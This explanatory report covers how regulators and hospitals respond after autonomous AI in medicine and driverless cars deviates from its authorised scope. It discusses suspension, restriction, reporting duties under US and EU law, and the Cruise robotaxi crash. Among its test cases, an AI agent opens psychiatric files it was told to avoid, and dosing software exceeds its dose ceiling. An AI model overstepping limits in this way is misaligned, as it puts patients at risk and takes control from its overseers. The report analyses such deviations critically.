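# Oversight of safety-critical AI after it has acted on its own: suspension, conditional deployment, special monitoring and restored autonomy

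## Background: AI that acts without approval, and what follows an incident

Much of the AI software in hospitals and vehicles gives information to a person, who then decides what to do. Some systems act without anyone approving the action at that moment, for example by renewing a prescription, adjusting a dose or applying the brakes. When such a system does something that nobody expected or authorised, someone has to decide whether it keeps running, under what limits, who monitors it, and when it may act on its own again.

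An *autonomous deviation* is an action that an AI system takes without a person's approval at that moment and that departs from its specification, its instructions, its authorised scope or the accepted standard of care. The *authorised scope* is the set of tasks, patients, places and conditions in which someone with the power to do so has permitted the system to act. For example, a robotaxi that drives beyond the streets its permit covers has left its scope, while one that misjudges a pedestrian on a permitted street is still within its scope but has departed from its specification. *Post-incident oversight* means the rules that apply to a particular system because of something it did, in addition to the rules for all such systems. A *serious incident* is an event that meets a law's definition of one grave enough that someone must report it. Many deviations hurt nobody and do not meet that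 definition.

### Advising, acting unless stopped, and acting alone

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies the ways people take part in automated decisions, roughly by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the system produces no result until they contribute, and a "switch" if the system runs by default and they can only prevent or change the result. Engineers have long ranked automation on a ten-step scale, where a computer that acts once the human approves is one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that this single step changes the kind of role the human has, and that the scale doesn't show this.

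When AI only advises, a person decides whether to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and scores the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reads the image and decides on treatment. Baum and Laux give a transport example in which a car proposes each lane change and carries it out only after the driver confirms.

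The same car may pick its own route around traffic and let the driver overrule it, so the AI acts unless a person intervenes. Automated insulin delivery works similarly. Software adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor, and the patient can interrupt it.

AI acts alone when no person could realistically step in, or when nobody has the job of doing so. Emergency braking is too fast for a driver to correct, and a driverless taxi has no driver. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software in 2018 that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The software does no more than refer the patient to a specialist, who then takes over. A pilot in Utah goes further by letting software renew prescriptions.

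Even here people keep some influence, because they can set the limits in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a person who adjusts the emergency brake's sensitivity, inspects how it behaves and adjusts it again. Much oversight after an incident follows this same cycle of adjustment and inspection.

Official vocabularies cut the same ground differently. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, a classification that the American Medical Association uses when it writes codes for medical services, has three categories: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. It divides the last into three levels. At Level I the software recommends, and a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II it must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel the impending action, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III it starts treatment actions by itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. By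 the gate test, then, "autonomous" software at Level I only advises. The FDA floated a four-step scale of its own in August 2026, in a discussion paper that Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, summarises. The terms match only roughly:

| What the person does | Common label | AMA category | FDA's four steps, from Lenz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve before anything happens | human in the loop | assistive, augmentative, autonomous Level I | non-directive; action directing |
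| Can stop or override an action that otherwise goes ahead | human on the loop | autonomous Levels II and III | action taking with clinician supervision |
| Has no part in the individual action | human out of the loop | none | fully autonomous |

*Review before action* means that a person approves each AI decision before it takes effect. *Review after action* means that a person checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they take effect. The length of the delay doesn't affect which term applies. If a batch of prescriptions waits overnight for a pharmacist to release it, this is still review before action, because the pharmacist can stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient.

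According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval of every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest option, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring by exception is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades over time. People who review aggregate results can handle any volume but notice individual harm late. For AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out a long series of steps, the book calls approval of each action inherently impossible. That is probably right, but it doesn't rule out requiring approval for the few steps that could do serious damage. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends this kind of mixture for infrastructure. Software would balance the load on a power grid in milliseconds without human involvement, but a person would have to approve restoring service after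 a failure.

### Five decisions after an incident

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with individual cases, as when a radiologist corrects one wrong report. The other two layers are slower. In systemic oversight, someone such as the system's designer watches results across many cases and retrains or redesigns the system. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The decisions that follow an incident mostly belong to these slower layers, because they concern what the system will do in the future and whom it will affect.

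The most urgent decision is whether to stop the system or let it continue. It is also the one made with the least information, usually before anyone knows what went wrong. A *suspension* is an order or decision that the system stop operating until it meets stated requirements. Stopping can also cause harm, because a medical tool no longer catches problems in patients once it is off, and a car can't safely shut off in the middle of traffic. The EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

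After an incident, someone has to find the cause, which may be the software, the person using it, the data it received or the way the organisation set up the task. Generative AI, which produces free text or images, makes the search harder. Many such products run on another company's model, and Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that limited transparency about that model makes it difficult to attribute an error to the device itself.

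If the system stays in operation or returns to it, its operation may be limited. A *targeted restriction* limits part of the operation, such as fleet size, place, speed or type of case, while the rest continues. *Conditional deployment* is permission to operate that depends on stated limits, supervision and evidence. The authority can widen or withdraw it. The two overlap in practice, but a restriction narrows an existing permission, while conditional deployment can apply from the start to a system that has never had an incident.

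A regulator can monitor an AI system more closely without limiting it, or the reverse. *Post-market surveillance* is the routine collection of safety data on a product after it has been sold or put into service. *Special monitoring* is closer observation and reporting than is routine for that kind of system, for a set period and a stated reason.

The last decision is whether to grant *restored autonomy*, which means letting a restricted or suspended system act again without a person approving each action. A period without incidents under restriction is weak evidence for doing so. If a clinician had to approve every action for three months and no patient was harmed, the software may have improved, or the clinician may have caught its mistakes.

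These decisions are rarely made in a neat order. Investigators may need to keep the system running under monitoring to find the cause of the incident, and a cause found late can reopen the question of whether to suspend the system.

### Why product approval leaves these questions open

Before a medical device is used, a regulator reviews the maker's evidence for a stated purpose and decides whether to allow the device onto the market. That evidence reflects the conditions of the tests. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, cites software that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that the software had learned to detect features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, so tests at that hospital alone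 would not have revealed the problem.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks may establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can drift as clinical practice, patients and the data reaching the software change, even if nobody has altered the product. The FDA asked the public what should trigger more intensive evaluation and how to respond when performance degrades, which suggests that it had not settled these questions.

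An incident provides evidence that wasn't available when the system was approved. The approval may have been based on an estimate of how often the system errs, and the incident may reveal a kind of error that the estimate left out. Rereading the approval file is therefore not enough to decide whether the system should run after the incident.

Regulators can approve some changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer sets out which changes it intends to make and within what bounds. The FDA already uses these plans, and Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists them among recent recommendations for the UK. They handle the changes a manufacturer intends but do much less about behaviour it never planned.

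Lenz reports that the FDA's device centre is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a request for feedback and sets no policy. Lenz doubts that the centre will make this trade readily, because in her experience it has been reluctant to do so, and she adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the trade remains hypothetical for those devices. If the FDA does make it, the agency will rely less on approval and more on decisions made after an incident.

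### Who can take the decisions

The **FDA** regulates medical devices and the companies that make them, but it doesn't generally supervise how an individual doctor or hospital uses a device. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, though the agency can order one when it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death. It can also require manufacturers to run post-market surveillance on certain devices. It still has only partial information about how devices perform in daily use. ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. The agency had by then authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

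In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can order a company to suspend supply of a device or recall it. Anyone can report a problem through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme already covers AI devices, though Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians don't know this. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) advised the government on a new framework, and the MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). Its priorities include stronger assurance after release, but the law has not changed yet.

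The **EU** has no single device agency. National authorities can restrict or withdraw a dangerous device, and private certification firms called notified bodies can suspend the certificate that a higher-risk device needs. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These requirements are not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include the medical device law.

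Federal and state regulators divide the oversight of driverless cars in the United States. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, while states grant permission to run a driverless service. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and it suspended Cruise's permits after a robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Unlike many device approvals, a permit gives the regulator a continuing relationship with one operator in one place, on terms the regulator can change.

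**Professional licensing bodies**, such as state medical boards, license people, so they can discipline a doctor who relied carelessly on software but ordinarily cannot suspend the software. Price complains more broadly that both national and hospital rules end up relying on the clinician at the bedside, who often lacks the time or training to judge an AI recommendation. If he is right, discipline after an incident may fall on the person least able to have prevented it.

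**Hospitals** can withdraw a tool from their own wards without waiting for a regulator. An *AI governance committee* usually makes this decision, and also approves and monitors AI tools used in care. A *clinical ethics committee* advises on ethical questions in patient care and usually cannot issue orders. An *institutional review board* approves and oversees research on human subjects and can suspend a study, so it has authority over AI only when the AI is part of research. Rare faults are hard for a hospital to recognise because it sees only its own patients. Price notes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI.

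**Developers** can often act fastest. A company that runs its software on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, and can change the software as well as restrict it. No regulator authorises general-purpose AI agents before release in the way the FDA authorises devices, so their developer is usually the first to decide how to respond, and sometimes the only one. The developer also earns money from continued operation and holds most of the records of what happened. Unless a law or contract requires it to share them, outsiders have to rely on its account.

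## What counts as an autonomous deviation, and which ones must be reported

An autonomous deviation is an action that an AI system takes without approval and that departs from a baseline, whether or not it causes harm. Most reporting laws apply when there is harm or a risk of it, and few depend on whether anyone approved the action. Many deviations are therefore never reported to regulators, and many of the reports regulators receive are about other kinds of events.

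### Acting without approval, and departing from a baseline

An action in this sense changes something outside the software, as when a pump delivers insulin, a car brakes, or a prescription goes to a pharmacy. A wrong number on a screen is not an action, even if someone acts on it.

The words "at that moment" matter because someone has nearly always approved something earlier, such as when a hospital bought the tool or a patient switched on the pump. If this general permission counted as approval, almost no action would count as autonomous. The definition considers only whether a person made the decision, regardless of how good the decision was. Awkwardly, this means that a doctor who clicks "accept" three hundred times a day without reading has approved every one of those actions, so none of them is an autonomous deviation.

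Besides the authorised scope, there are three possible baselines. The specification is the maker's description of what the system does and how well. The instructions are what a user or hospital told this particular system to do. The accepted standard of care is what a competent clinician would do in the same circumstances. For a vehicle, the nearest equivalent is what a competent and careful driver would do.

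Departing from any one of the four baselines counts as a deviation. If only the specification counted, a maker could prevent deviations on paper by writing a vague one. An agent that did excellent work in a database it had been ordered to stay out of would not be deviating if the standard of care were the only baseline. The standard of care is also the hardest to apply, because competent doctors disagree. A system that picks one of two commonly used treatments hasn't departed from the standard of care, though it may have departed from instructions that named the other treatment.

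### Malfunction, declining accuracy, misuse and user error

The FDA's device-reporting rule (21 CFR Part 803) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. An advisory tool can malfunction without acting, for example by displaying the wrong patient's scan. A system can also deviate without malfunctioning, for example when a car's software works exactly as its engineers specified but does something no careful driver would do.

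Declining accuracy, which engineers call drift, is a property of many outputs taken together. Suppose a dosing system gave one wrong dose in 1,000 last year and gives five in 1,000 this year. Each wrong dose may be a deviation, but the increase is drift. An investigator can examine a single wrong dose using the records from that day, but has to count errors over months to detect drift.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a system outside its purpose, and user error is a person's mistake in operating it. If a clinician uses an adult dosing tool on a child because nothing better is available, the clinician has gone outside the authorised scope, but the tool has operated as instructed. If the tool's specification includes an age check that should have rejected the child's record, the clinician has misused the tool and the tool has also deviated.

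These distinctions have a limited effect on what must be reported. The FDA's rule lists user error among the ways a device can contribute to a death or serious injury, alongside malfunction, poor design and faulty labelling, so a manufacturer must report a death even if it can show that a nurse pressed the wrong button.

### Five test cases

A programmed manoeuvre can be a deviation when it is carried out in a situation the engineers didn't foresee. For example, a driverless car meets an obstruction it can't classify, so it stops and waits, as programmed. The obstruction is a fire crew at work, and the car is now blocking an ambulance. The software worked as designed, but the stop is a deviation because a careful driver would have pulled aside.

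If the car is compared with a driver who had the same view of the street and the same time to decide, some bad results won't count as deviations. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry and no driver could have stopped, the car that hits her hasn't deviated, but its operator must still report the crash.

An operator whose driverless car blocks an ambulance may not have to report it. The federal crash-reporting order applies only when a vehicle hits something or contributes to another vehicle's collision, so it would not require a report even if a patient died because the ambulance was late. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) warned developers about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares,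 smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA can act on such events when it learns of them, and members of Congress have since introduced a bill with enforceable standards for how these cars behave around emergency crews.

Surgical navigation software shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head. If the display is wrong by several millimetres and the surgeon damages an artery by relying on it, the software has malfunctioned, but this isn't an autonomous deviation because the surgeon moved the instrument. The category exists to guide what happens afterwards, and nobody can restrict or restore the autonomy of a system that never had any. This reason still holds if one argues that the event should count because the surgeon can't see the tip and has little choice but to trust the display. The useful remedies are a corrected display, a warning about its margin of error, or withdrawal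 of the product. In the United States the event is reportable because a device may have contributed to a serious injury.

**An insulin overdose.** An automated system delivers far too much insulin overnight, and the patient has a seizure and needs emergency treatment. The system acted alone, so the question is whether it departed from a baseline, and that depends on the cause:

- The software miscalculated. This is a deviation from the specification.
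- The glucose sensor read too high, and the software calculated the right dose for a false reading. The software did its part correctly, but the system consists of sensor, software and pump together, and it gave an overdose. This is also a deviation.
- The patient entered a large meal and fell asleep without eating it. The system did what its specification and instructions required, so this is user error.

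All three are reportable in the United States because the patient suffered a serious injury. Suppose instead that an alarm wakes the patient, who drinks some juice and is fine. The manufacturer must still report the miscalculation or the sensor fault if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, but it doesn't have to report the uneaten meal.

**An agent that opens forbidden files.** An AI agent tidying a hospital's appointment records opens a folder of psychiatric notes that its instructions had placed off limits. It changes nothing and hurts nobody. This is the clearest deviation of the five cases, because the agent left its authorised scope on its own. It makes no difference that the agent's password opened the folder, because access doesn't imply permission. The intrusion into a Medicare portal in 2026 raised the same question of permission.

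Safety laws barely cover this case, because no device injured anyone and no vehicle crashed. Privacy law may cover it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal-data breach that puts people at risk. But the regulator it notifies will be concerned mainly with the exposed records, and may have little interest in whether the agent is safe to leave running.

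Suppose a hospital's dosing software exceeds its fixed ceiling for a sedative when a patient isn't responding, and the patient recovers sooner than the doctors expected. This is a deviation because the software departed from its specification. It may also be reportable in the United States despite the good outcome, because the test for a malfunction there is what harm would be likely if it happened again, and software that ignores its dose ceiling could kill the next patient.

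### Whether a good outcome should excuse a deviation

The sedative case is arguably excusable. The protocol exists for the patient's benefit, and experienced doctors depart from guidelines when a patient needs something the guideline's writers didn't foresee. A hospital that treated every departure as a fault might miss a better treatment.

One good result is very weak evidence that a deviation was safe. Suppose that exceeding the ceiling helps most patients but seriously harms one in 50. The chance that the first ten patients all escape serious harm is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. A hospital that excused deviations with good outcomes would most likely excuse ten in a row, without investigating any of them, before a patient was seriously harmed.

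The comparison with doctors is weak too. A doctor who departs from a guideline can give a reason beforehand, colleagues can challenge it, and a licensing board can hold the doctor responsible. Whoever authorised the dosing software had evidence only about how it behaved below the ceiling, so exceeding the ceiling was an unapproved experiment on the patient, even though the patient recovered.

The outcome shouldn't decide whether an event counts as a deviation or whether the hospital investigates it. The response should depend on what the same action could do to the next patient, and a single recovery is little evidence of that. If a deviation keeps turning out well, the hospital has a reason to study it formally. If the study supports higher doses, the hospital can raise the dose limit, and the same action is then no longer a deviation. For emergencies, the hospital can write an exception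 into the authorised scope in advance, with its own upper limit.

### Reporting duties in the United States

Medical device manufacturers must report to the FDA when information reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They may report malfunctions but don't have to, and individual doctors and patients have no duty to report anything. This leaves a gap for AI that acts alone, because the hospital is often the first to notice a deviation that hurt nobody, and it doesn't have to report it.

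For vehicles, the current rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to named companies and covers both Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human driver supervises, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all the driving under at least some conditions.

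A company must file a report within days if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into monthly reports. The reports cover crashes in which property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

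Some of the order's definitions are broad. A car is "involved" in a crash if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision, even if it touched nothing. Because of the 30-second window, a crash still counts if the system handed back control just before impact. The deadline runs from when the company has notice from any source, including a news story, whether or not it has checked the facts.

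Until 2025 companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they now have five. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contact the agency directly right after a notable crash. NHTSA estimates that its changes to the order cut the annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Five days is probably soon enough to open a defect investigation, which takes months. But it is a long time to wait when deciding whether to take a fleet off the road immediately, and for that decision the agency now depends on companies contacting it voluntarily.

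Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Earlier versions of the order imposed similar duties, and Cruise breached them by filing incomplete reports on its 2023 crash.

The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation software, the written narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which it was meant to drive). That last item is the closest indication in the report of whether the car had left its authorised scope. The public may therefore learn of a crash without being able to tell whether it involved such a deviation.

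### Reporting duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is serious if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system may cause the result directly or indirectly, so an incident could qualify if a tool misreads a scan and leads a doctor to withhold treatment, even though the tool did not act on its own. Most deviations that hurt nobody fall outside Article 73, because one of the four results has to occur.

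If the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, the text the European Union (2024) adopted limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental-rights law. A death must instead be reported to the device authorities under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation also covers events that might have led to death or serious deterioration, so it includes some near misses that Article 73 leaves out. A diagnostic tool that regularly underrated the pain of patients from one ethnic group, and so delayed their treatment, might be reportable under both laws. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the European Commission proposes the same split for other sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure.

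The deadlines under the main rules are as follows:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health or the FDA requests it | Now |
| FDA device reports | Hospital | 10 working days | Now |
| NHTSA order, serious crashes | Manufacturer or operator | 5 calendar days | Until April 2028 |
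| NHTSA order, lesser crashes | Manufacturer or operator | 15th of the following month | Until April 2028 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Now |
| AI Act Article 73, from Latham & Watkins | Provider | 15 days; 10 if the incident may have caused a death; 2 for a widespread infringement | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

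Hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system, which the AI Act calls deployers, will also have to tell the provider "immediately" when they identify a serious incident. Under the Commission's draft guidance, this means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The same guidance says that nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes until the authorities know about the incident. A software company may want to send out a fix overnight, but the fix might destroy evidence of what went wrong even if it protects the next patient. Switching the system off avoids that problem if patients can do without it.

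Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs, which an investigator would need to compare what the system did with what it was allowed to do. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

None of these AI Act reporting duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, such as medical devices.

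Strictly, the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and regulates them before sale. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it only concerns high-risk systems, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for incident reporting. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), since updated, records that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026.

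Many systems will stay outside the Act even after these dates. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and this test applies to each type and model. An AI device launched in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt for years, and apparently so could new copies of the same model. Because AI software is updated often, how long a system stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant changes.

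How much of the AI Act will apply to medical devices is also partly undecided. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing most AI medical devices from the Act. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 left that proposal out, so the Act and the Medical Device Regulation should both continue to apply. This matters for systems that act alone, because the Regulation has no human-oversight requirement. However, the Omnibus lets device law replace particular AI Act requirements where it protects people at least as well. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

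### What the reports can show

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons keep track of their instruments during sinus operations. Its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system, which had been on the market for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing.

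Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connects the device or its AI to the injuries.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25 a year, by a rough calculation. These figures don't account for how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it in many more operations after 2021, reports would have increased even if the device was no worse. The reports are also unconfirmed, and the FDA doesn't intend them to establish causes.

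It is also unclear whether the AI performed the task that allegedly failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported errors concern the position of the instrument, and tracking that position is a different task. The fault could be in the tracking, in the new software, or in how the two work together. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, and he was a paid consultant to Acclarent. A count of reports can't separate out the surgeon's role either. The increase is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but it doesn't show that the AI injured anyone.

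Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a recall means that the manufacturer or the FDA decided the product needed correcting or removing. According to Reuters, a team from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in a research letter published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025. The team found that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar FDA rules. This fits the worry that testing before approval misses problems that appear in ordinary use. However, a manufacturer may recall an AI device for a bad cable or a labelling mistake, so the totals don't measure how often the AI was at fault or acted outside its limits.

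The crash data have a different weakness. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of its order, some companies reported Level 2 driver assistance as automated driving, and others did the reverse. These errors make autonomous deviations harder to identify, because they mix up cars that were driving themselves with cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often AI incidents trigger the duties regulators have set for them. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 after removing scams, misinformation and other cases that didn't fit. They used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance with provisions of the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute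 of Standards and Technology. Among incidents serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% of the records contained no sign of a formal report. In 57.5% of the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, usually after the harm and under outside pressure.

The 82.9% figure measures how seldom public accounts of an AI failure mention a formal report. A journalist may not have known about a report, or may have left it out. The figure can't be a rate of lawbreaking, because Article 73 applied to none of these incidents. Its start dates are still in the future.

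Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a different result. The organisation's own monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents, and 87.5% of those showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected. They caution that 24 is a small number and that well-run organisations may simply be better at both detection and compliance. A more basic problem is that their coding scheme counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance with the monitoring duty. An incident caught by internal monitoring was therefore likely to score well on monitoring, whatever else the organisation did.

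Outsiders detected the other 456 incidents, 95% of the total, and this finding doesn't depend on that scoring. But the share is probably too high for all AI failures, because companies that quietly find and fix a problem seldom appear in a public database. Deviations that hurt nobody are especially likely to be missing, since usually only the organisation running the system can notice them.

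## Suspending or restricting a system, and the Cruise robotaxi case

A regulator that learns of a deviation can suspend the system, restrict it, have its maker repair it through a recall, or withdraw it permanently. In US law, a *recall* includes correcting a product where it is as well as taking it back, so a software recall is often just a download. *Permanent withdrawal* ends permission to sell or operate a system, with no plan for its return.

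The effect of these measures depends on what the permission covers. California gives driverless-car companies permission to operate, so a suspended fleet has to leave the road at once. The FDA gives manufacturers permission to sell, so when it suspends a device's approval, the maker must stop selling it, but devices already in hospitals and homes keep running unless someone tells their users to stop.

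### The legal test for each measure

| Measure | California driverless cars | US medical devices | EU medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury (30 days' notice), or imminent hazard (no notice) | Reasonable probability that further distribution of an approved device would cause serious harm or death | The manufacturer no longer meets the requirements for its certificate |
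| Targeted restriction | The same risks, when full suspension isn't needed | Without limits on who may prescribe or use the device, there is no reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Unacceptable risk, with limits in proportion to it |
| Recall with a software fix | A safety defect under federal law; California has no recall test of its own | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death, if the FDA orders the recall; most are voluntary | The fix prevents or reduces the risk of a serious incident |
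| Permanent withdrawal | The same grounds as suspension | The device is unsafe or ineffective; for a ban, an unreasonable and substantial risk that new labelling can't cure | Unacceptable risk that the manufacturer has failed to correct |

The California column follows the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. The rules list further grounds, such as misrepresenting safety information, which allows the DMV to act immediately. An open federal recall of the driving software also allows immediate suspension, but only of the recalled vehicles.

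The grounds for restricting, suspending and revoking a permit are almost identical, so the choice among them is largely up to the DMV. The law firm Covington points out that the rules also don't define "unreasonable risk". The DMV must lift even a revocation once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

The FDA has to order a device recall in steps. It first tells the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to instruct doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The agency can require a recall only after the manufacturer has had a chance to ask for a hearing. The FDA can suspend an approval only for devices that went through premarket approval, its most demanding route. Most AI devices reached the market by easier routes, so the FDA relies mainly on recalls for them.

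EU device law uses "recall" more narrowly, to mean getting a device back from its user. It calls a software fix that a manufacturer sends out for safety reasons a "field safety corrective action". The AI Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system, which suits software better because there is usually nothing to send back.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. To charge for rides, it needed authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport, as well as its DMV permits. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise expand its paid service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April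 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It considered both too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected number of incidents but doesn't change how the remaining cars drive.

The serious crash happened within two months. The facts below are from the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets, and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before it stopped again with her trapped.

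A Cruise spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the car tried to pull over because it had detected a collision (*California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns*, 2023). Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road, but here the software carried out the programmed manoeuvre when any careful driver would have stayed still. The DMV based its safety finding on the attempt to pull over and didn't fault the car for the initial collision with the pedestrian.

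The next day, Cruise staff met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol and showed them video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the drag from another government agency, asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. By then, Cruise's driverless cars had kept running with the same fault for 22 days after the crash.

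Cruise denied that it had withheld video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later reported that staff had tried to play the whole recording, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had described the drag aloud. This account makes it less certain that Cruise staff deliberately concealed the drag at the meeting.

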